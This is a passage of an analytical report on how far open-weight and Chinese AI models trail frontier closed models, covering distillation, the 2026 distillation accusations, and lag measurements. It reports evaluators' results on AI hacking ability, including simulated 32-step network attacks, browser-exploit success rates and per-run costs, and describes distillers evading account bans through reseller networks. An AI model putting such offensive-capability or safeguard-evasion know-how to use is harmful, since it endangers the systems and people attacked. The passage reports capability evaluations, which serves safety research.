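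Followers can also buy some of what they need. Much of today's training happens in *environments*, sets of automatically marked practice tasks from which a model learns by trial and error. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) describes a market in which the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, which their followers, often Chinese, later buy at a steep discount. This favours the followers, because the leaders pay for the development.

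### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation favours followers most clearly, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from. The follower sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning written out, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In the original, stricter sense of distillation, the weaker model learns the probabilities that the stronger one gives to every possible output. An outsider usually sees only the finished text, but that is enough to transfer a good deal of capability.

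DeepSeek showed this with its own R1. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI lists the results, in per cent:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (easier maths) | GPQA (PhD-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
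| Qwen, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

R1 is much bigger than its row suggests, because it has 671 billion parameters but uses only some of them at a time. The smallest Qwen model scores 86% as high as R1 on MATH but less than half as high on GPQA, a multiple-choice test where guessing alone would earn 25%. A follower can therefore fit a narrow skill into a model small enough for a laptop, but harder problems and broad knowledge need a larger one.

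The saving in compute varies just as much. Without distillation, a developer would need hundreds of times the compute or more to reach the same MATH score, but only several times as much to reach the same GPQA score. Ho distrusts figures that differ so widely between two tests and looks for broader evidence, but there is little of it. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, although OpenAI's mini models often do worse at recalling facts.

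Ho guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold but does not close it. In the previous section's model, the leader's effective compute grows about 14-fold a year, so a follower with a tenth of it is about ten and a half months behind. If distillation makes the follower three times as efficient, the delay falls to about five and a half months (own calculation). That is roughly the lag people report for open models, though other things could explain the match.

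Distillation may matter less as trial-and-error training grows. Lambert argues in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that a model now improves more through its own experience than by imitating the smartest available teacher. But a stronger model can also help with trial-and-error training by writing the practice tasks and marking the attempts. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of using Claude this way.

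### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the three companies got around this by using resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once, and each account Anthropic banned was replaced with a new one. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria and write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer.

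Anthropic then accused Alibaba of the largest campaign it had yet seen, in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). By September Anthropic had raised its figure considerably, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The last column of the table (own calculation) assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a guess by Lambert that Epoch AI also uses.

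| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | 290 billion |
| Alibaba, May to July | over 151 million | 1.5 trillion |

DeepSeek's total is smaller than the 4 billion tokens it used to distil its own R1 into Qwen, so it can explain only a small part of DeepSeek's achievements. MiniMax's total could have made more difference. Lambert thinks that about 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

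The US government went further in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese developers in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and called distillation the "critical core" of their work. On 30 September, OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of distilling models, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

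The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered the February accusation when TechInformed covered it, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. In July Huang denied that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then said Moonshot had drawn on Fable, one of Anthropic's newest models. In 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a Moonshot employee jokes that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record, pointing out that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July.

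The joke is evidence against the idea that Moonshot built K3 entirely from Fable's answers. But Anthropic released Fable before the US Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June, so Moonshot may have had some access to it about five weeks before K3. Five weeks is too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but a developer might be able to add another model's answers in the final stage of training.

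China's Ministry of Commerce dismissed the charges as lacking any evidence and added that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). In September, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Some independent researchers also complained about the lack of evidence on K3 (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

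Large-scale distillation probably took place. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But it has not published the underlying records, it competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips. The agencies' advisory contains at least one obvious mistake. Its list of models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

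"Critical core" also looks too strong. It doesn't fit well with the amount of compute that MiniMax and Zhipu spend on experiments, and 李 reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, while attacking K3's release, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. How much followers rely on distillation matters because the agencies want American companies to detect distillers and subtly alter the answers they receive. Effective defences could stop most followers if distillation were the core of their work. But if Ho's estimate is closer to the truth, the arithmetic above implies that such defences would put followers about ten months behind instead of about five.

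### From a few developers to everyone

Distillation on this scale helps companies that already have thousands of chips and skilled researchers. A small state or an insurgent group has neither, so it benefits only when one of those companies releases its weights. Anyone who downloads them gets the result of the research, failed experiments, data and final training run without paying for any of it. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot, some of Claude's programming skill may have passed through that Chinese company to Cursor, which is American.

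Anyone who downloads a model still needs the hardware to run it. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. That would fill more than 40 top gaming cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each (own calculation), so most people can't run K3 at home, but a ministry or a medium-sized firm could. Others can rent access to open models from a host. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for its customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. A customer who falls out with one host can use the same model through another. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert expects open models to be the only way for most countries to gain a foothold in AI of their own.

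The form of release affects whether a developer can later withdraw a model. In June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced models, for fear that foreign military intelligence would use them, Anthropic disabled access to both worldwide, AsiaOne reports. It could do so because both models run only on machines that it or its partners control.

Nobody could do the same to K3. An open-weight model is a set of files that works without contact with its developer, even offline, and anyone who has the files can copy them. The developer can take down its own download page, put stricter terms on the next version, or sue users in countries where a court will hear the case. None of this affects a copy already on a hard drive in a barracks. The developer also cannot fix existing copies if someone discovers a year later that the model is unexpectedly good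 at hacking power stations.

Governments can still forbid people to use a model. According to China's Ministry of Commerce, nearly 200 American start-ups urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, apparently because they thought a ban would hurt them. But a ban mostly binds people who obey the law, and a group planning to seize power already intends to break more serious laws. The permanence of released weights also protects law-abiding users. A small state that runs its tax office on a downloaded model doesn't have to worry that a decision in Washington or Beijing will switch it off.

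### Who decides whether there will be another release

Developers can't take back a model they have openly released, but they can choose not to release the next one. The best open models used to come almost always from Meta. By February 2026, Lambert observes, the open models that people discussed as rivals to the frontier all came from China. The supply of new open models therefore depends on a few companies, most of them in one country, and these companies change their minds about whether to release their models.

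Ho's main example is Meta. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". The company later reportedly discussed abandoning its largest Llama 4 model in favour of a closed one, and then planned to keep its next generation closed too. In April 2026, just before Ho's article appeared, news came that Meta would "eventually" offer open versions after all. Alibaba opens most of its models but has kept the best ones closed since mid-2024, and Ho sees signs that it is becoming more closed. Baidu, another Chinese company, instead opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's example.

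Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. According to Ruberry, Anthropic says the model rivals Mythos at hacking. Even a short delay matters to mid-tier actors because it adds to the lag of everyone who depends on downloads, while the developer already has the model.

Developers may stop releasing open weights for commercial reasons before security fears stop them. A developer that gives away its best model loses much of the revenue it could have earned from it, and competition among open models is fierce. Lambert notes that only the most successful ones find many users, and expects many small and medium-sized developers to move into niches or change their business plans. Ball's main complaint about K3 was that open-weight models also reduce the leading developers' commercial returns on frontier models.

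In October 2026 the Chinese government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* describes an exemption for technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The current draft is lenient towards open models, but if a developer needs even a simplified licence for a new release, officials can delay or refuse it, and mid-tier actors in other countries would have no say.

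### What mid-tier actors would have left

If open-weight releases stopped tomorrow, mid-tier actors would keep the models they had already downloaded but would stop getting better ones. At the frontier's recent pace, the gap between the best open and closed models on Epoch AI's capability index would grow from 8 points to about 22 within a year (own calculation).

They could slow this down by distilling newer closed models into the old open ones. The 4 billion tokens that turned Qwen into a reasoning model would cost $40,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million, which even a small firm could afford. The firm would have to get past the defences that Anthropic and others are building, and the results would probably be best in narrow skills. Renting a closed model would give a mid-tier actor more ability than distillation, but only while the seller and its government allowed it.

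A state could also train its own model. Suppose Singapore spent its whole language-model budget, roughly $50 million, on a single training run at the end of 2026. If GPT-4 cost $100 million in 2023, and the price of effective compute has fallen 3.9-fold each year since, as in the previous section's model, the money would buy about 60 times GPT-4's effective compute. The leaders would have passed that level in autumn 2024, so Singapore would be about two years behind. If Singapore spent three-quarters of the money on experiments first, it would be closer to three years behind (own calculations). This assumes Singapore could find the staff and would still learn about new methods after the companies that publish them became more secretive.

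An insurgent group would not have that option, and neither would most firms. They would have only old downloads and whatever closed services they could access under false names.

Models already downloaded might be enough for a local seizure of power if, as the previous section suggested, work such as censorship needs only a fixed level of ability. The opposition would have the same models, but it might not be able to buy better ones abroad as easily as the government could. The effect on global dominance is more straightforward. States that rely on open models would fall behind the leaders as fast as the frontier advances, leaving the leaders with fewer close rivals.

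## How far behind followers are: measurements from 2025 and 2026

Evaluators measure a follower's lag by finding the earliest closed model that matched or beat the follower's score on the same test. Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The first closed model to beat that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. K2.6 was therefore five months behind when it was released (own calculation).

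This is a *backward-looking* lag, the time since the leaders were at the follower's current level. Someone who wants to know when today's best AI will be widely available needs the *forward-looking* lag, the time a follower will take to reach today's frontier. Nobody can measure the forward-looking lag until the follower reaches that level.

The two can differ a lot, even for one model. Raschka compared models on the Progress Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November 2026, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. K3.1 Pro also beat the older Claude Fable 5, which had come out on 9 June, 148 days before K3.1 Pro (own calculation). K3 had failed to beat Fable 5 in July. Counted from June, the wait for an open model to match Fable 5 may therefore have been nearly five months, although the backward-looking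 lag in November was only two.

Between releases, the backward-looking lag grows by a day every day. K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December, though the model had not changed. The lag also depends on which release date is used. Raschka puts K3 at 95 days behind, counting from the day its weights came out. Counting from Moonshot's launch of the model on 16 July gives 84 days (own calculation). Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights after the launch to finish safety work, which makes the choice of date even less clear for that model.

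### General ability

Epoch's index puts models that took different tests on a single scale. It gives each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s, gives each model one ability c, and picks the values that make this formula fit the real scores best:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. This shared scale lets researchers compare models from 2023 and 2026, even though tests from 2023 are now too easy to tell today's models apart.

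In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3. In May 2026 it put the lag at four months for the year so far. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Epoch had changed its method. The October figure averages the delay over all the scores that both open and closed models had reached. The May figure averages over days, and it counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the data. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the May lag would have been six months, a larger change than the half-month difference between the two studies.

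The same problem affects the comparison between countries. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, yet their average lag is longer than the roughly three months for open models. Part of the difference probably comes from the country comparison's stricter rule, which counts two models as level only if their scores are within one point. Another part may come from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open model that Epoch rated level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024. It lowered the average lag of open models but not that of Chinese ones.

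Other evaluators rated Llama 3.1 lower. Raschka puts it 71 days behind at release. Cloutier and colleagues, who rescale each era's tests so that the best model scores 100, give it 86 against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. By their measure, no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 that December. Llama 3.1 was therefore level with the frontier, two months behind it or further behind, depending on which tests the evaluators used and how they combined them.

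Kimi K3 led to a similar dispute in July 2026. American officials and company leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and K3 seemed to end that comfort. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated K3 comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated its lag on two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. K3 was about one and a half months behind on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index, where its preliminary score was 155.5.

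The article also forecast how long Chinese models would take to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and offered only to selected users. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's score at 161 and extended the trend in Chinese models, which would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. Moonshot's own trend was steeper and would reach it in late December 2026, after 8.6 months.

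The forecast is longer than the backward-looking lag because Anthropic, the leader, was improving faster than Moonshot. K3 scored about 5.5 points below Mythos Preview. Moonshot, at 13.8 points a year, would need nearly five months to gain that much, while Anthropic, at 25 points a year, would need less than three (own calculation).

K3.1 Pro's results suggest the forecast was a little pessimistic. Fable 5 scored 160 on Epoch's index, almost the same as the estimate for Mythos Preview. K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on Raschka's measure seven months after the Mythos announcement. But the two results come from different indexes, and K3 had looked much closer to the frontier on Artificial Analysis' tests than on Epoch's.

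### Hacking

Hacking is the dangerous ability with the most thorough measurements of how far followers lag. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of this lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI gave models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen suited someone technical with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. This four-month lag held at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

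AISI then tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack. In "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines, an attacker must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking even at release. AISI therefore put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

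The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. The same comparison between V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 gave $0.28 and $12.50. An attacker could buy about 70 full runs of V4-Pro for the price of one run of Opus (own calculation), though repeated runs help little if the model keeps getting stuck at the same step.

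*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used different tests and also found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. It found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That makes GLM-5.2 four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall. Two government institutes have now found a four-month gap in hacking, which is fairly strong evidence about this one model.

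However, those four months end in February, and in April the leaders made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat that jump. Later in July, the two institutes tested K3 together (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so six and seven times.

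The difference was larger on a test of building attacks on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The leading models gained full control of the target, meaning they could run any code on it, in 20 of 41 cases on average, while K3 never did. The institutes called their results preliminary, and K3's overall hacking score is based on that single benchmark.

In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help, five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. This gap is an observed forward-looking lag, though for a single ability, and it is shorter than the 8 to 11 months that scaling01 had forecast for matching Mythos Preview in general. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with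 Z.ai, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking.

A model can acquire an ability without being as good at it as the model that had it first. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) placed GLM-5.3 in October 2026 where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The simulated networks are also easier to attack than real ones, because nobody defends them and setting off an alarm has no consequences. This affects open and closed models alike, so it casts more doubt on what either could do to a real company than on the lag between them.

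### Public tests make followers look closer

Many of the tests behind these figures are public, which probably makes the lags look shorter than they are. A developer can train on the published questions, sometimes by accident, if they appear with their answers in text from the web. It can also try several versions of a model and keep the one that does best on well-known tests. Both practices raise a model's scores more than its ability. If followers do this more than leaders, they will seem to catch up faster than they do.

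GLM-5.2, for example, came closer to GPT-5.5 on a public test than on an unpublished one. Z.ai described the model's programming ability as somewhere between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make it between three weeks and two months behind. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of problems from real software projects, CAISI measured 75.3% for GLM-5.2 and 81.0% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 1.4 times those of GLM-5.2 on the public test and 5 times on the unpublished one (own calculation). CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which puts it more than four months behind.

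The same pattern appears across more tests. In spring 2026, open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. These figures come from about 110 cases in which a closed model was the first to pass a certain score, usually a multiple of 5%, and an open model later passed it. The lag on both kinds of benchmark was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Epoch AI likewise warns that its four-month figure may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests.

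The lag measured on private tests may be somewhat too high, however. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower a model's score unnoticed. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of supposedly private tests, which would make their models look better than they are. The lag in everyday work could be longer than on either kind of test, because the leading companies have more business customers to learn from and depend less on benchmark scores.

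The effect of a test's secrecy on the measured lag is hard to separate from the effect of the kind of work it requires. PortBench is private, but it is also a long task in which early mistakes can spoil later steps. GLM-5.2's lag was four months on AISI's narrow tasks and nearly seven on its network attack, which took many more steps. AISI could not tell whether the models got stuck because they lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because they could not carry out a long plan. It also had fewer networks than narrow tasks, so it treated the longer lag as weaker evidence.

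K3's results varied even more. The Decoder reports that K3 came first, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631, when human voters ranked models on how well they build the visible part of websites. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced maths problems that Epoch keeps largely private, K3 scored about 39%, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic came close to 90%. A buyer could reasonably conclude from these results that China had caught up in building web pages but not in advanced maths.

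### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

The table lists the main measurements in order of the period they cover. All are backward-looking lags.

| Period or date | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI, general ability, open models | 3.5 |
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI, general ability, Chinese models | 7 |
| January to September 2025 | AISI, hacking | 6 to 10 |
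| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI, general ability, open models | 4 (6 under a stricter rule) |
| Spring 2026 | 17 benchmarks, open models | 4 to 6 public, 8 to 10 private |
| June 2026 | AISI, hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| June 2026 | CAISI, GLM-5.2 | 4 for hacking, 6 overall |
| July 2026 | scaling01, general ability, K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 |
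| October 2026 | Barry, hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| November to December 2026 | Raschka, general ability, K3.1 Pro | 2 at release, 3 a month later |

AISI provides the best evidence that the lag has shrunk, because it ran similar tests in both years. Barry's longer figure from October does not show that the lag has grown again, since it comes from a different index and a later model. The best evidence that the lag has grown is the benchmark comparison from spring 2026, in which it rose on both public and private tests. But that rise starts from an unusually low point. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, whereas Chinese developers had needed 14 months to match GPT-4. Followers will therefore tend to appear to be catching up if the measurements begin with GPT-4, but falling behind if they begin with R1.

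Taken together, measurements since the start of 2025 don't show the gap steadily growing or shrinking. The best open models have mostly been three to eight months behind the leaders, and perhaps ten months behind on private tests. Unreleased models may be even further ahead.

Even a steady lag of this size can leave a large gap in capability. According to scaling01, the length of programming task that the best AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that pace, a leader four months ahead can handle tasks twice as long as the follower's, and a leader eight months ahead, four times as long (own calculation). The frontier has shown no sign of slowing. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that two models had reached 166 on Epoch's index and two others had scored higher (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The best score in April had been about 159, so the frontier gained at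 least seven points in six months, at least as fast as its average since late 2024.

### The user's own delay

All of these figures describe the best open model at or soon after its release, usually one from a leading Chinese developer. A mid-tier actor is further behind, because it must first choose a model, find machines to run it on, test it and adapt it to its own work. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented, recent Nvidia data-centre chips (H200, B200 and B300), and even then used a compressed version. An actor that wants to run its model on a single graphics card must use a smaller one, and such models were 6 to 12 months behind in 2025, as an earlier section described.

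A firm that builds on another company's model can add little further delay. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, when it was almost six months behind the closed frontier on Epoch's index. Cursor had built Composer 2 on it by March, so the starting model was about seven months behind when it reached Cursor's customers (own calculations). Cursor's further training will have closed some of that gap, at least for programming.

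Few governments can move that quickly, and some will not accept a Chinese model. The best American open model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure, about three months further back than K3.1 Pro. If a ministry insists on an American model and needs a year to approve and install it, the model will be about 18 months behind by the time staff can use it. If the length of tasks AI can handle keeps doubling every four months, frontier models will by then handle tasks more than 20 times as long as the ministry's model can (own calculation).

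## What keeps the leaders ahead: AI-driven research, compute and unreleased models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets roughly the ability the leaders had some months earlier. The download doesn't include the leaders' chips, their research methods or the newer model they may already be using in private. Each of these advantages could leave followers further behind even if open releases continue.

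### A constant lag can hide a growing gap

Suppose a leader and a follower both gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, the frontier's average pace since late 2024. The follower is six months behind, so the gap is 7 points. The leader then starts using AI to do its research, and its pace doubles to 28 points a year. One kind of follower copies everything the leader does with a six-month delay, including the speed-up. Another can't copy the speed-up and stays at 14 points a year. The table shows what happens to each (own calculation).

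| Months after the leader speeds up | Gap to a follower that copies the speed-up | Gap to a follower that doesn't | Lag of the follower that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 points | 7 points | 6 months |
| 6 | 14 points | 14 points | 6 months |
| 12 | 14 points | 21 points | 9 months |
| 24 | 14 points | 35 points | 15 months |

For the first six months, the two followers are indistinguishable. Both stay exactly six months behind the leader while the capability gap doubles, because both are still making the advances that the leader made at its old pace. A steady lag is therefore weak evidence that followers are keeping up, at least soon after the leaders accelerate.

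The effect on task length is larger. If the length of task that the best AI can complete doubles every four months, a leader six months ahead can complete tasks 2.8 times as long as the follower can. If it doubles every two months, the leader can complete tasks 8 times as long (own calculation).

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer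 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

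Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ..." This suggests that it thinks its rivals don't yet know everything that sped up its own work.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's recent speedup may have come from large-scale reasoning training, which had helped OpenAI a year earlier, rather than from AI assistance. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, and Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again on top of the gain from reasoning, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it originally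 did, and it isn't. Epoch AI likewise found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models.

The two explanations have different consequences for followers. If the speed-up comes from a new training method, each developer that adopts the method gets a single boost, and followers adopted reasoning within months. If it comes from AI doing the work, research could keep getting faster, starting at the companies with the best AI. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits nostalgebraist's account fairly well. But METR saw internal evidence that isn't public, and still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI.

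OpenAI's data also show faster progress in pretraining, the first stage of training. In November 2026 the company published the *perplexity* of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, and its logarithm is the loss discussed in the section on falling costs. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under the convergence model, the decline should have slowed, because a leader with less loss left to remove should make smaller gains each year.

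Human researchers may have produced much of this drop. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud, the code name for the model it finished around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After fixing its problems, the company could have applied its accumulated ideas and trained several larger models in quick succession. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admitted testing the models on only a small amount of text.

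Loss also leaves out whatever a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), also cautioned that loss misses this later training when he published the company's own falling loss curve on 4 December.

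Pretraining is improving again, which may make it harder for followers to keep up. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, so most of its progress in that period came from later stages of training. DeepSeek reproduced the most important advance from those stages, reasoning, in four months. Better pretraining usually requires paying for a new run from scratch, so followers could find the gains of 2026 harder to copy. Kimi K3.1 Pro is some evidence against this, since it was only about two months behind the leaders when Moonshot released its weights in November.

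### Can followers automate their research too?

Followers can also use AI to do research. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 or rent a closed model to write training code, so the research speed-up from AI might spread along with the models.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) provides a way to test this argument, although the essay is about the leaders. Cotra asks how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if the company's progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment or see the redacted evidence.

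Better methods must account for the whole speed-up in effective compute if training compute grows no faster than before. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods make it six times as efficient each year, as in the estimates quoted earlier, methods would have to improve 2.9 times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double (own calculation). Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour L and experiment compute E matter about equally, which makes the rate of discovery R proportional to the square root of their product:

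R ∝ √(L × E)

If experiment compute stays the same, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold speed-up from the company's internal models.

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, according to Kwa (2026), another METR researcher. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa's models imply that coding agents alone have made researchers more than twice as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Cotra's tenfold figure is also very uncertain because it depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally.

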